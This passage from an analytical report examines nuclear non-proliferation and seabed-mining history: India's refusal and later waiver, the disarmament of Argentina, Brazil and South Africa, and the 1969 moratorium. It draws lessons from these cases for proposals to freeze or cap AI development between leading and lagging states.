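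4. India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, and China helped Pakistan with its weapons. The treaty did not stop this or punish it.
5. The test-ban treaty of 1996 would have narrowed India's options further. It could not enter into force unless India and 43 other named states joined, which Singh considered coercion.
6. If deterrence works for Western countries, nobody has explained why it should not work for India. India therefore tested, and then offered to stop testing and to promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

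Singh used "apartheid" mainly to mean that some states have nuclear protection and others don't. A reliable guarantee of protection would have answered much of this complaint, though India's non-alignment made one hard to accept. He wrote that India had sought such guarantees in the 1960s without success.

The second step is weaker than the fifth. India was not a member in 1995, so the extension placed no new duty on it. The test ban, however, could have closed an option India still had. In Outlook India's *The Pralay Mythology*, one speaker said India might have got a reference to disarmament into the test-ban treaty, but never intended to join it. This suggests the ban's effect on India's programme mattered more than its wording.

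The timing also suggests that planning a freeze in advance may push states to act before it takes hold. The non-proliferation treaty's cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no state could rush to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. The test ban had yet to take effect, so a state close to a working deterrent had reason to test before the pressure against testing grew.

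Other accounts disagree about how far security explains the tests. A critic in the magazine Himal argued that India was safer in early 1998 than a decade before because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* found a new consensus among Indian leaders that security required the bomb, and a strong public desire for international recognition. In a 2016 Brookings book chapter, Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, traced them to long-standing differences over the rules. Pakistan tested its own devices on 28 and 30 May, which reduced any advantage India had gained.

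### The exemption of 2008

The United States punished India for the tests but later made an exception for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a law of December 2006 let the president waive several requirements for nuclear trade with India, and the two governments settled the text of an agreement in July 2007. The other exporters still had to agree, and they did so by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

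India's side of the exchange, as listed in *India NSG Exemption* (2008), was to:

- separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civil ones under international safeguards
- sign an Additional Protocol
- refrain from transferring technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium
- control its nuclear exports and bring its rules into line with the group's

In return, exporters could sell reactors, fuel and technology for India's inspected civil plants, even though its weapons sites remained closed to inspectors. India kept its arsenal and left 8 of its 22 power reactors outside the arrangement. It restated its voluntary halt to testing, but Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported that the waiver did not directly mention future Indian tests. Several of these commitments continued what India was already doing. The inspections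 were a bigger concession, because they covered reactors India had built itself.

Critics objected that India now had both nuclear weapons and access to nuclear trade. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". Imported fuel could free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons. The peace organisation WILPF (2008) said the waiver violated the treaty's rules and condemned the "strong-arm pressure" Washington had put on six governments that openly opposed it. These were Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland, all treaty members without nuclear weapons.

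Their grievance was understandable. In 1995 the treaty's members had agreed that new supply deals should require full inspection and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. States that kept this promise now saw India, which was outside the treaty, get similar trade without making it. Since the group decides by consensus, any one of the six could have blocked the waiver, but none was willing to oppose the United States alone.

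India's refusal therefore worked in the end, but only 34 years after its first test. Washington had reasons to make an exception for India, which was a large market and a possible counterweight to China. Pakistan had also stayed out of the treaty and tested, but it received no such waiver. Even India's exemption was not entirely secure. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group later tightened its rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology, the United States and France had to state that the change did not detract from the 2008 decision, according to The Hindu.

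A government considering refusal has to weigh the chance of a later exemption against the harm of being shut out until then. A small country with no powerful friend has almost no chance of one. A large country may reasonably expect the leading states to need it eventually, and that expectation would make threats of exclusion less effective at getting it to sign.

### What India asks for now

India still calls for disarmament on equal terms. On 19 October 2026, Indian member of parliament Manish Tewari addressed the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. News India Times (2026) reports that India wants step-by-step disarmament within a universal, non-discriminatory framework. India also offered to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement and reaffirmed its voluntary moratorium on nuclear tests.

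The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons seems to meet the demand for equality, but India has not joined it and says it is not bound by it. Trivedi wanted the nuclear powers to stop production as soon as other states renounced the bomb. India now has its own growing arsenal, and a disarmament process in which all states act together requires little of India until the United States, Russia and China agree to act.

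## Argentina, Brazil and South Africa: why three states gave up the bomb

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa stayed outside the NPT for its first two decades, as India did, and each built plants that could have made material for bombs. South Africa also built six bombs. All three later joined the treaty, South Africa in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Few other states have given up the means to make nuclear weapons after building them. Brazil also produced the fullest early statement of the lock-in objection, that limits freeze states at their current rank.

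### Araújo Castro and the freezing of world power

João Augusto de Araújo Castro was Brazil's foreign minister in 1963–64, led its mission to the United Nations from 1968 to 1971, and then became ambassador in Washington. His best-known statement of the thesis is *The United Nations and the Freezing of the International Power Structure* (1972), an article that grew out of a speech to Brazil's National War College. He had made the same case in December 1970, in a lecture to military officers in Washington (Araújo Castro, *El Continente Americano dentro de la Problemática Mundial*).

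The argument starts with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after which the United States and the Soviet Union began to negotiate directly and constantly. They remained rivals, but they shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war and in preventing new powers from challenging them. Other states lost influence as a result. At the Geneva disarmament talks, eight countries, including Brazil, were supposed to mediate between the two blocs. When the NPT came up, the superpowers chaired the talks together and sided with each other against the mediators.

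Araújo Castro thought the superpowers were freezing the distribution of world power at two arbitrary dates. The first was 24 October 1945, when the UN Charter came into force and gave five states permanent seats and vetoes. The second was 1 January 1967, the NPT's cutoff for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state. Each text turned a temporary advantage into a legal right, and its holders could block any amendment. The Charter had limited their privileges to peace and security, but the NPT extended them to science and technology.

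He also objected that the treaty treated strong countries as adult and responsible, and weak countries as neither. This reasoning assumed that power makes governments prudent, and he thought all of history showed otherwise. *Um mundo que também é nosso* (2013), a study of his career by the Brazilian diplomat Vargas, reports his complaint that the treaty limited some states' sovereignty without limiting the weapons. Brazil and others also feared losing the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, although they had little idea at the time what those uses would be.

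He soon applied the idea to other subjects. Rich countries were urging poor ones to control population growth, which he compared to fixing the divisor, population, when the real task was to increase the dividend, national income. Stabilising poor countries at their current level, he said, would keep them very poor. He made the same argument about pollution rules, saying that most of the world had not yet had the chance to be polluted and that two-thirds of humanity had more to fear from hunger than from pollution. As Vargas explains, such a rule, by starting from the present, excuses the damage that rich countries did while they industrialised, just as the NPT excused the bombs that five countries already had.

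Araújo Castro accepted that states would eventually have to give up some sovereignty for common purposes, but he wanted them to become equal and independent first. He also thought Brazil should do more than refuse limits. After the NPT passed, he proposed using General Assembly resolutions to give the nuclear powers specific duties, so that other states could at least shame them for breaking their word. When a UN committee for natural resources was proposed, he advised his government to help write its mandate instead of opposing it.

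Pakistan and others raised the same kind of objection in 2026, that pacing AI could become gatekeeping. "Freezing" is a slightly misleading name for what the NPT did, because a true freeze would also have stopped the superpowers' arsenals from growing. Trivedi had offered to accept such a freeze on India's behalf. Araújo Castro complained that the treaty did not limit the strong states, which would become even stronger. He was describing what this report earlier called a limit on followers.

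#### Who loses from a freeze

Araújo Castro thought a freeze would matter little to small countries but would badly harm a country with Brazil's potential. He classed Brazil as "supermedium", along with India, Italy and Canada, and liked to say that Brazil was "condemned to greatness". This fits the test in the first section, which predicts the stiffest resistance from states with a real chance of catching up. According to Vargas, he also remarked that Brazil was not yet powerful enough to favour the freeze. The word "yet" suggests that he objected to Brazil's place in the ranking at least as much as to the ranking itself.

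Araújo Castro's argument was self-interested, but his description of the superpowers has held up fairly well. The economist and former planning minister Roberto Campos called the thesis an invitation to a conspiratorial reading of history. But Araújo Castro expected Washington and Moscow to remain in confrontation for years or decades while cooperating on a few shared interests, and he never claimed they were allies. Coe and Vaynman later modelled much the same arrangement.

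Araújo Castro's argument left out two points. First, a weaker state also gains when its neighbours accept a limit. Argentina had the most advanced nuclear industry in Latin America, so a treaty that bound both countries would have given Brazil some protection. Second, a country can rise without the restricted technology. Araújo Castro saw this happening in 1971, when Washington opened relations with China and stopped exchanging dollars for gold. He took the decision on gold as an admission that Japan and West Germany, neither of which had a bomb, were now economic powers. Vargas writes that Araújo Castro became increasingly convinced that attempts to freeze world power would fail.

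The NPT is good evidence that leading states will write an unequal rule, but poor evidence that such a rule freezes a country's overall rank. A cap on AI could do more to freeze it if AI, unlike nuclear weapons, turns out to matter across the whole economy.

### Two enrichment programmes

Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3–5% and a bomb usually needs about 90%, but the same kind of enrichment plant can produce both. A country that learns to enrich uranium for peaceful reasons has therefore learned the hardest part of making one type of bomb.

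Argentina began building an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, in the late 1970s, and kept it secret. A 1978 American law had cut off nuclear exports to countries that did not put all their nuclear plants under inspection, and Argentina wanted its own fuel supply. The military government told Brazil's president of its success before announcing it publicly in November 1983, weeks before it handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín.

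Brazil started openly in 1975, when West Germany agreed to sell it up to eight power reactors, with enrichment and reprocessing technology, all under inspection. The United States objected strongly, and the German enrichment method worked badly. From about 1979 the Brazilian armed forces ran a parallel programme without international inspection. The navy, which wanted fuel for submarine reactors, developed centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. President José Sarney announced in September 1987 that Brazil had mastered enrichment, and he too told Argentina beforehand.

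Neither Argentina nor Brazil had produced enough material for even one bomb, and accounts differ on whether either intended to build one. Asterisk includes both among states with active weapons programmes. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who has studied Argentina's nuclear decisions, argues that it never wanted the bomb and that Americans misread its desire for technological independence. There is more reason to suspect that part of Brazil's military wanted one. In 1986 the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo revealed a shaft about 320 metres deep at an air force base in the Amazon, apparently suitable for a nuclear test. President Fernando Collor closed it in front of cameras in September 1990, and the New York Times reported the next month that his government had uncovered a military plan to build a bomb.

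Brazil had a shaft and a plan but was still some way from having a weapon, and Collor had a political interest in appearing to have brought the generals under control. Some officers probably wanted the option of a bomb, but there is no good evidence that any Brazilian president ordered one.

### Presidents' visits, then inspectors

Argentina and Brazil had competed for influence in South America for generations, but their relations began to improve while both were still under military rule. In 1979 they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. Both also resented the NPT and American export controls. In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (2015), an oral history edited by Rodrigo Mallea, Matias Spektor and Nicholas Wheeler, former officials from both countries describe this shared grievance as one of the things that brought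 the two states together.

Alfonsín and Sarney met at Foz do Iguaçu in November 1985 and set up a joint group on nuclear policy. Alfonsín's government had suggested mutual inspections, but Brazil was not ready. Instead, the presidents showed each other their most sensitive plants. Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, and Alfonsín went to the Brazilian navy's enrichment centre at Iperó in April 1988. Sarney then toured Argentina's unfinished reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November.

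The presidential visits made it harder for military planners in Argentina and Brazil to justify a bomb by pointing to what the other country might be hiding. Technical staff came with each president and learned roughly what the plant could do, though they could not measure how much uranium was missing. Faking such an invitation would also have been politically risky.

Binding rules came under the next two presidents, Carlos Menem and Collor. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and to give up all nuclear explosions, including supposedly peaceful ones. The agreement created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC, which works as follows:

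- each government reports all its nuclear material to the agency, which keeps common accounts
- Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones
- the two countries have equal numbers on the governing commission and take turns at running the staff

In December 1991 Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a further agreement that added international inspectors. It came into force in 1994. That year, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, Latin America's ban on nuclear weapons, also took full effect in both countries.

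### Why they accepted a neighbour's inspectors

By 1994 Argentina and Brazil had accepted inspections of all their nuclear material, as the NPT requires of states without the bomb. They had therefore agreed to nearly all the substance of the treaty while still refusing to join it.

Equality explains part of this. Under ABACC, Argentina and Brazil have the same duties, whereas the NPT lets states that tested a bomb early enough keep theirs. The two governments also wrote the ABACC rules themselves, while the superpowers had given the mediators in Geneva an almost complete draft of the NPT. Brazil's government could present the arrangement to its public as a joint project with Argentina, which was much easier to defend than giving in to Washington.

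The agreement also let each government learn at once, from its own inspectors, what it most needed to know: whether its neighbor was building a bomb. An Argentine bomb would have threatened Brazil far more directly than American or Soviet missiles did, and the NPT could assure Brazil about Argentina only if both joined.

But equality was easier to achieve here than it would be between most leaders and followers, because the two programmes were at a similar stage and neither side had to give up a large lead. India and China were not so evenly matched in 1968, and neither are Kenya and the United States in AI. ABACC shows how two rivals of similar strength can restrain each other, but not how to persuade a weaker state to accept a stronger one's advantage.

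### Joining the treaty, and what Brazil kept

Argentina joined the NPT in February 1995. Menem had made close relations with Washington the centre of his foreign policy, and the treaty fitted that aim. Brazil did not join until 1998. In its report to the 2015 review conference (*Mise en œuvre du Traité sur la non-prolifération des armes nucléaires*), the Brazilian government said it had joined because tensions had eased after the Cold War and the 1995 conference had strengthened the treaty's review process.

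The second reason is hard to accept as stated, because the 1995 conference also made the treaty permanent, which was closer to what Araújo Castro feared than to what he hoped for. Brazil more likely joined because doing so now took away very little freedom, while staying out would have left it outside the treaty with India, Pakistan and Israel. Its 1988 constitution already restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes, its plants were already open to inspectors, and the regional ban already prohibited it from having a bomb.

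Brazil's refusal to give up its centrifuges is more informative. It opened a commercial enrichment plant at Resende in 2006. Two years earlier, it had argued with the IAEA about screens that hid the machines from inspectors. Brazil said it was protecting industrial secrets, and the two sides eventually agreed that inspectors would get a limited view.

Brazil also kept its submarine programme. Inspection agreements let a state use nuclear material in a submarine reactor under special arrangements, because the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not every military use of nuclear energy. This leaves a gap in inspection, since inspectors cannot easily visit a submarine at sea. In the early 2020s Brazil opened talks with the IAEA on how the arrangements would work.

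Brazil still refuses the Additional Protocol, a position it wrote into its 2008 defence strategy. It has lost little by refusing. When the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on selling enrichment technology in 2011, the group accepted membership of a regional system such as ABACC as an alternative to the protocol.

Brazil also kept its grievance after joining the treaty. Souza (2014), in *O resgate da discussão sobre o "congelamento do poder mundial"*, traces the return of Araújo Castro's theme, the "freezing of world power", under Presidents Lula and Dilma Rousseff, when raising Brazil's international standing was again a central aim. At the 2022 NPT review conference, Brazil's delegation, in its *XRNPT* statement, praised the 2017 ban treaty for delegitimising nuclear weapons "as instruments of power". A state can thus join an unequal treaty and continue to oppose the inequality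 as a member, with more right to demand that the leading states keep their promises.

### South Africa's six devices

South Africa had its own uranium and enrichment process. In the early 1970s its government approved research on peaceful nuclear explosions, which became a weapons programme within a few years. In 1977 Soviet and American satellites spotted preparations at a test site in the Kalahari desert, and South Africa abandoned the test under foreign pressure. By the end of the 1980s it had six complete devices and parts of a seventh. They were simple designs using highly enriched uranium, and no country has confirmed that South Africa ever tested one.

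South Africa meant to use its bombs to draw the United States into its defence. Portugal's withdrawal from Angola in 1975 had brought Cuban troops and Soviet weapons close to the South African army in Namibia, and the white government could not count on Western help because of apartheid. Officials planned at first to neither confirm nor deny that the arsenal existed. If an invasion threatened, they would reveal it privately to Western governments, and then, if necessary, announce it publicly or test a device. They hoped Washington would step in rather than let a nuclear crisis develop. The strategy did nothing to stop the protests and guerrilla attacks inside the country, which were a greater danger to the government than invasion.

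F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and quickly ordered a plan to end the programme. The enrichment plant for bomb material closed in February 1990, and workers took the devices apart over the following year or so. Asterisk dates the dismantling to 1989, which was the year of the decision. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 as a state without the bomb. De Klerk did not disclose the former arsenal until 24 March 1993, when he told parliament, and by then his government had destroyed most of the design papers.

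#### The end of the war, sanctions and the transfer of power

De Klerk said South Africa gave up its bombs because the threat had gone. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba had agreed that some 50,000 Cuban soldiers would withdraw and that Namibia would become independent, and the Berlin Wall fell a year later. Waldo Stumpf, who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and helped to plan the dismantling, gave much the same account in *Arms Control Today* in 1995–96, adding that the bombs had become an obstacle to the country's return to the international community. His account is valuable because so few documents survive, but he was describing his own side's decision after it had won international praise.

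Sanctions explain South Africa's decision less well than the timing suggests. The main conditions for lifting American sanctions concerned apartheid, such as freeing political prisoners and repealing racial laws, although President George H. W. Bush lifted most of them on the day South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most foreign governments had imposed sanctions over apartheid and did not know for certain that South Africa had a bomb. Earlier nuclear sanctions had even made South Africa more self-reliant, because it responded to the loss of American reactor fuel by enriching its own uranium.

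Sanctions still made isolation more damaging, and a government that wanted to end it had to reassure other countries about its nuclear plants. In 1987, when other members were threatening to suspend South Africa from the IAEA, President P. W. Botha said he was willing to discuss joining the NPT, but he kept building bombs.

Many outside observers suspect that de Klerk also wanted to keep nuclear weapons from a government led by the African National Congress (ANC), which was friendly with Libya and Cuba, though he and Stumpf gave other reasons. The speed of the dismantling and the destruction of the papers fit this suspicion, but they also fit a wish to stop weapon designs from spreading. The decision came before de Klerk legalised the ANC in February 1990, but he was already planning negotiations and must have known that they might lead to an ANC government.

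Peter Liberman's article *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001) compares explanations based on outside threats, bureaucratic interests and the pull of the world economy. They are hard to separate because the war ended, the president changed and the government sought a way out of isolation, all within about a year. The end of the war probably made disarmament safe and the coming transfer of power probably made it urgent, but neither alone explains why the government acted when it did.

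### Four explanations compared

| State | What it had | What it gave up | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | An uninspected enrichment plant and an unfinished reprocessing plant | Secrecy and the legal option of a nuclear explosion | Reactors, enrichment knowledge and a nuclear export industry |
| Brazil | Uninspected centrifuges and a possible test shaft | Secrecy and the same legal option | Enrichment, the submarine programme and freedom from the Additional Protocol |
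| South Africa | Six devices and the plants that made them | The devices and its production of bomb material | Its stock of highly enriched uranium, under inspection |

The security explanation fits South Africa best, because its government saw a specific military threat and then saw it recede. It also explains why Argentina and Brazil could relax once each had seen the other's nuclear plants. But the two had never been close to war in this period, and the nearest thing to a nuclear threat that Argentina faced came from Britain, a nuclear power that defeated it in the Falklands in 1982. Alfonsín, elected the following year, opened Argentina's plants to Brazil rather than speeding up the nuclear program, which suggests that defeat by a nuclear power is not enough to make a government want the bomb.

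In *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994), Etel Solingen traced restraint to domestic economic policy. Governments that open their economies need foreign investment, loans and technology, she argued, so they and their supporters lose more from a suspicious nuclear programme. Governments that protect domestic industry have less to lose, and can use the programme to rally nationalists. This fits the timing of the binding agreements well. Alfonsín and Sarney were democrats but not economic liberalisers, and they stopped at visits and declarations. Menem and Collor both set out to open their economies, and they accepted full inspection within about a year of Collor's inauguration. De Klerk also wanted to bring South Africa back into world markets. The theory fits less well with the first steps, which Argentina and Brazil took under military rule, and it does little to explain the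 particular fear of handing bombs to the ANC.

Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that leaders decide to build a bomb when they combine fear of a particular enemy with great pride in their nation. Argentina's leaders had the pride, so they refused the NPT and wanted enrichment, but they did not see Brazil as a mortal enemy. This explains better than the other theories why a country might fight for years to keep an option it never used. It may also help explain South Africa's decision. Botha stayed in office for some eight months after the peace agreement without ending the programme, whereas de Klerk, who later said he had never been enthusiastic about it, moved to end it almost at once. The explanation risks being circular, because researchers usually judge leaders' attitudes after they know what those leaders decided.

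Outside pressure stopped a South African test in 1977 and made nuclear technology slower and more expensive to acquire, but it also pushed all three countries towards making their own fuel and gave Argentina and Brazil a common complaint. Pressure worked better once governments wanted what other countries were offering. In 1990 Germany, Brazil's main supplier, said it would require full inspection as a condition of new nuclear exports. Collor wanted foreign technology, so this mattered more to him than American objections had mattered to the generals.

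#### How much was reward?

All three states benefited from disarming, though none received a large payment for it. Argentina and Brazil gained easier access to technology and seats in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Argentina later sold research reactors abroad, including one to Australia. South Africa gained a reputation that immediately made it influential, and in 1995 it helped negotiate the indefinite extension of the NPT.

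These gains probably sped up decisions that had other causes. South Africa gave up its bombs mainly because the threats it faced had changed and white rule was nearing its end. In Argentina and Brazil, a bomb had never been worth much to the people who took power in the 1980s, and opening the economy gave them more to lose by keeping the option. V, the value of catching up in the earlier test, had fallen before any of the three states accepted the limit.

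South Africa gave up the most, but its leaders no longer wanted its bombs. Some Brazilian officers may have lost a bomb they wanted, but the presidents who overruled them did not want one. Governments usually kept what they still valued, as Brazil did with its submarine and its centrifuges. South Africa has also refused American requests to give up its remaining highly enriched uranium, even under a government that never wanted the bombs.

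Thirty-five years after the NPT took effect, Brazil and South Africa still described their restraint as half of an exchange. Their foreign ministers and those of five other states without nuclear weapons (Amorim, Aboul Gheit and colleagues) wrote that their countries had renounced such weapons while keeping an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology. In return, they expected the five nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals.

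## The seabed moratorium of 1969: when poorer states asked for the freeze

In December 1969 a group of developing countries asked the United Nations to halt all mining of the deep ocean floor. Only a few rich countries had any prospect of mining there. Brazil, whose UN mission Araújo Castro then headed, was among the sponsors.

### Nodules and the common heritage of mankind

The minerals were polymetallic nodules, lumps of manganese and iron with smaller amounts of nickel, copper and cobalt, which lie loose on the seabed. Malta's ambassador, Arvid Pardo, described them in a speech on 1 November 1967, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967). He said they look like potatoes and cover about a fifth of the Pacific floor at depths of 1,500 to 6,000 metres. Drawing on a book by John Mero, he said the copper in the Pacific nodules would last 6,000 years at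 the world's rate of consumption, against 40 years for known reserves on land. He added that a ton of nodules would cost about $28.50 to mine, ship and process, and its metals would be worth $40 to $100.

These figures were far too hopeful, and nearly sixty years later commercial mining has still not begun. But in 1967 a rush for the seabed looked plausible. Pardo expected the countries with the technology to divide the ocean floor among themselves and put weapons on it. He also feared for countries that depended on mineral exports. Mero calculated that a mining operation big enough to supply all the nickel the United States used would also produce three times as much manganese and twice as much cobalt as the country consumed, which would push prices down.

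The law at the time favoured the states with the best technology. A 1958 convention gave each coastal state the seabed off its shores to a depth of 200 metres, or as far beyond that as anyone could exploit it. Cyprus's delegate pointed out in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1683rd Meeting* (1969) that this no longer set a limit, since engineers would soon be able to work at any depth.

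Pardo's alternative was to treat the deep seabed as the "common heritage of mankind". As Denmark explained at the same 1969 meeting, the United Nations would be responsible for ensuring that mining served everyone, under criteria set in advance, so no state could take any of the area for itself. This rule is stronger than the old freedom of the high seas, under which a ship keeps whatever fish it catches. The General Assembly adopted the principle in December 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions.

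### What Resolution 2574 D said

Writing rules for the seabed would take years, and the developing countries worried that nothing would be left by the time the rules were ready. Mexico's delegate, García Robles, said the freeze would give negotiators time and ensure that nobody took the resources for private profit in the meantime.

In Resolution 2574 D of 15 December 1969, the UN General Assembly (1969) declared that, until an international regime existed:

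- states, companies and individuals "are bound to refrain from all activities of exploitation" of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction
- "No claim to any part of that area or its resources shall be recognized."

The text forbade exploitation but not exploration, so companies could go on surveying sites and developing equipment. It also did not define where national jurisdiction ended. Although it used the word "bound", it had no binding force, like most General Assembly resolutions.

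The moratorium formally applied to every country, but it stopped only those that could otherwise have started mining the deep seabed. Nobody was mining there yet, so the rule had no existing lead to protect, and in practice it worked much like a limit on leaders.

### Who voted for it

The UN General Assembly's *Question of the reservation exclusively for peaceful purposes of the sea-bed* (1969) records the final vote as 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions. The committee vote two weeks earlier was closer, at 52 to 27 with 35 abstentions, and the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (1969) lists it country by country. By region, it divides as follows:

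| Region | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Africa | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| Europe, North America and Oceania | 4 | 22 | 5 |

The United States and the Soviet Union voted together against the freeze, as they had for the NPT the year before. Nearly all other industrial countries joined them, apart from Sweden and Finland. India, which had rejected the NPT as unequal, voted for the freeze, as did Pakistan, Nigeria and Kenya.

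But more African states abstained than voted in favour. The Philippines abstained because the area the freeze covered was unclear, and others may have had the same doubt. Fear of cheap minerals does not explain the pattern well either. Copper exporters such as Chile, Zambia and Peru voted in favour, but Gabon, which exported manganese, abstained, and Canada, a major nickel producer, voted against.

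The Assembly agreed much more easily on research. On the same day as its moratorium vote, the committee voted 99 to 1 to request a study of what an international seabed authority might look like. Mongolia cast the one vote against by mistake. The United States supported the study as a "purely procedural action" that committed it to nothing.

### The case against the freeze

The opponents gave their reasons in a UN press release and an American statement, both enclosed in a letter from the law firm Nossaman, Waters, Scott, Krueger & Riordan (1969).

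The most common objection was that the freeze would backfire. It applied only beyond national jurisdiction, so a state that wanted to mine could claim more of the sea. The American delegate, Christopher Phillips, predicted "a race to grab and hold the seabed". Norway, Canada and France made similar arguments. Japan wanted a freeze on claims, but thought a freeze without a defined boundary could legitimise the excessive claims some states had already made.

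Phillips also argued that slower technology would help no one, because there would be no proceeds to share if nobody learned how to mine the seabed. He preferred to let work continue without prejudging the eventual boundary, and wanted the future regime to grandfather investments that firms had already made by giving them "due protection".

Malta, Pardo's own country, cast the most surprising vote against the draft. The measure was meant to prevent lock-in, but Malta objected that it would cause it. Its delegate said the draft would penalise states that had not yet claimed anything beyond national jurisdiction, because countries with large claims would keep them while more restrained ones could claim no more.

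Events partly supported these critics. Chile, Ecuador and Peru, all sponsors of the resolution, already claimed 200 nautical miles of sea, and the freeze did not affect those claims. Brazil extended its territorial sea to 200 miles in March 1970, three months after the vote. Over the following decade such zones became normal, and the 1982 convention gave every coastal state rights over the resources within 200 miles. Most of this would probably have happened without the freeze, because governments wanted the fish and the offshore oil, but it still shows that the freeze required little of its supporters.

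The vote fits the idea that lagging states back a freeze when it binds the leaders and leaves their own claims open. It is weak evidence for that idea, though, because the supporters had no seabed mines to give up and no prospect of opening any soon. By the earlier test, they lost no growth, and their chance of catching up rose while the leaders waited.

India's later behaviour is better evidence. India had objected to special rights for early movers before it had a seabed programme of its own. By the early 1980s it had one, and the conference that wrote the 1982 convention agreed to protect the sites of early investors, listing India with France, Japan and the Soviet Union. India accepted these rights and in 1987 became the first to register a site.

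### Part XI: sharing the seabed

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, finished in 1982 after nine years of talks, wrote the common heritage principle into treaty law. Its Part XI created an International Seabed Authority to run the deep seabed on behalf of mankind. The main dispute was over who would do the mining. Many developing countries wanted the Authority to mine through its own company, the Enterprise, while industrial countries wanted the Authority to license private firms.

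The developing countries had the votes, but the industrial countries had the machines. A United Nations conference paper acknowledged that the distribution of seabed technology was neither fair nor under the Authority's control, and that the Authority therefore needed some special relationship with those who owned it. The compromise was the "parallel system":

1. A company or state that wants to mine surveys a site large enough for two mines of equal value.
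2. The Authority chooses one half and reserves it for the Enterprise or for developing countries.
3. The applicant mines the other half under a contract.

The applicant does not know which half it will get, so it has good reason to divide the site fairly. The Authority also gets a surveyed site without paying for the survey, which lets it work around its lack of expertise.

The Enterprise needed equipment and money to mine the reserved sites, so Part XI required contractors to sell it their mining technology on fair commercial terms if it could not buy the technology elsewhere. Member states had to finance its first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts. Contractors would pay the Authority a fixed fee of $1 million a year. Once production began, they would owe either a charge that rose from 5% to 12% of the value of the metals, or a lower charge plus a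 share of their profits. A ceiling on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

The idea of a freeze came back during the talks as a threat. One draft called for a review of the parallel system after 20 years and a moratorium if the review failed, but the committee could not agree on this, according to a United Nations record. The final text instead let three-quarters of the members change the system for everyone if a review conference could not reach agreement within five years.

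### How the refusal led to the 1994 agreement

The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and President Reagan announced in July that he would not sign. He accepted most of the convention but objected to Part XI, especially the forced sale of technology, the production ceiling and the possibility that other countries could amend the rules without American consent. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. Several industrial states passed their own mining laws, starting with the United States in 1980, and agreed to respect each other's sites.

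Developing countries kept ratifying the convention, and in November 1993 it reached the 60 ratifications it needed to enter into force a year later. They were about to acquire an Authority and an Enterprise that few rich countries would pay for, and a technology-transfer rule that would bind almost none of the countries that had the technology. The UN secretary-general had started informal talks on a revision in 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the result by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions.

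| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise | Members must finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must begin with joint ventures |
| Technology | Contractors must sell it to the Enterprise if it is unavailable elsewhere | No compulsory sale; members promise to cooperate |
| Payments | Rates fixed in the treaty | Most rates removed; the Authority sets them later |
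| Production | A ceiling to protect mines on land | No ceiling; limits on subsidies instead |
| Votes | No guaranteed seat for the United States | A guaranteed seat if it joins; small groups of major consumers or investors can block decisions |
| Changing the system | Three-quarters of members could eventually bind the rest | That power removed |

The ban on national claims, the reserved sites and the principle of common heritage survived, but poorer countries lost most of the provisions that would have brought them money or technology before mining began.

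The refusal of the United States and its allies to join was one of several causes of the changes. By 1990 metal prices had been low for years and few people expected mining soon, so the benefits developing countries were giving up looked distant. Many of these countries had also turned towards private investment at home, and the collapse of the Soviet bloc had weakened the case for a state-run mining company. Even so, the changes match the American objections of 1982 so closely that they probably would not have happened if the United States and its allies had joined at the start.

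The concessions also failed to bring in the United States, which had most wanted them. It signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the agreement or the convention. Lagging states that weaken a treaty to attract a leader should therefore try to get the leader's ratification first. The same risk would apply in AI to any promise of shared computing power or model access that depends on the leaders' money.

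Delay also did little harm to the seabed's poorer claimants. Nodules grow by a few millimetres in a million years and will still be there after another decade of talks. An AI lead, by contrast, may compound during negotiations. At the recent growth rate of AI chip sales, the computing power sold each quarter would rise about sixfold over two years of talks, with most of it going to the leaders. A leader that stayed outside the treaty could therefore build up an advantage while waiting for better terms. A freeze on AI would also start from very unequal positions, whereas in 1969 no country had yet begun mining the seabed.

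### The mining dispute since 2021

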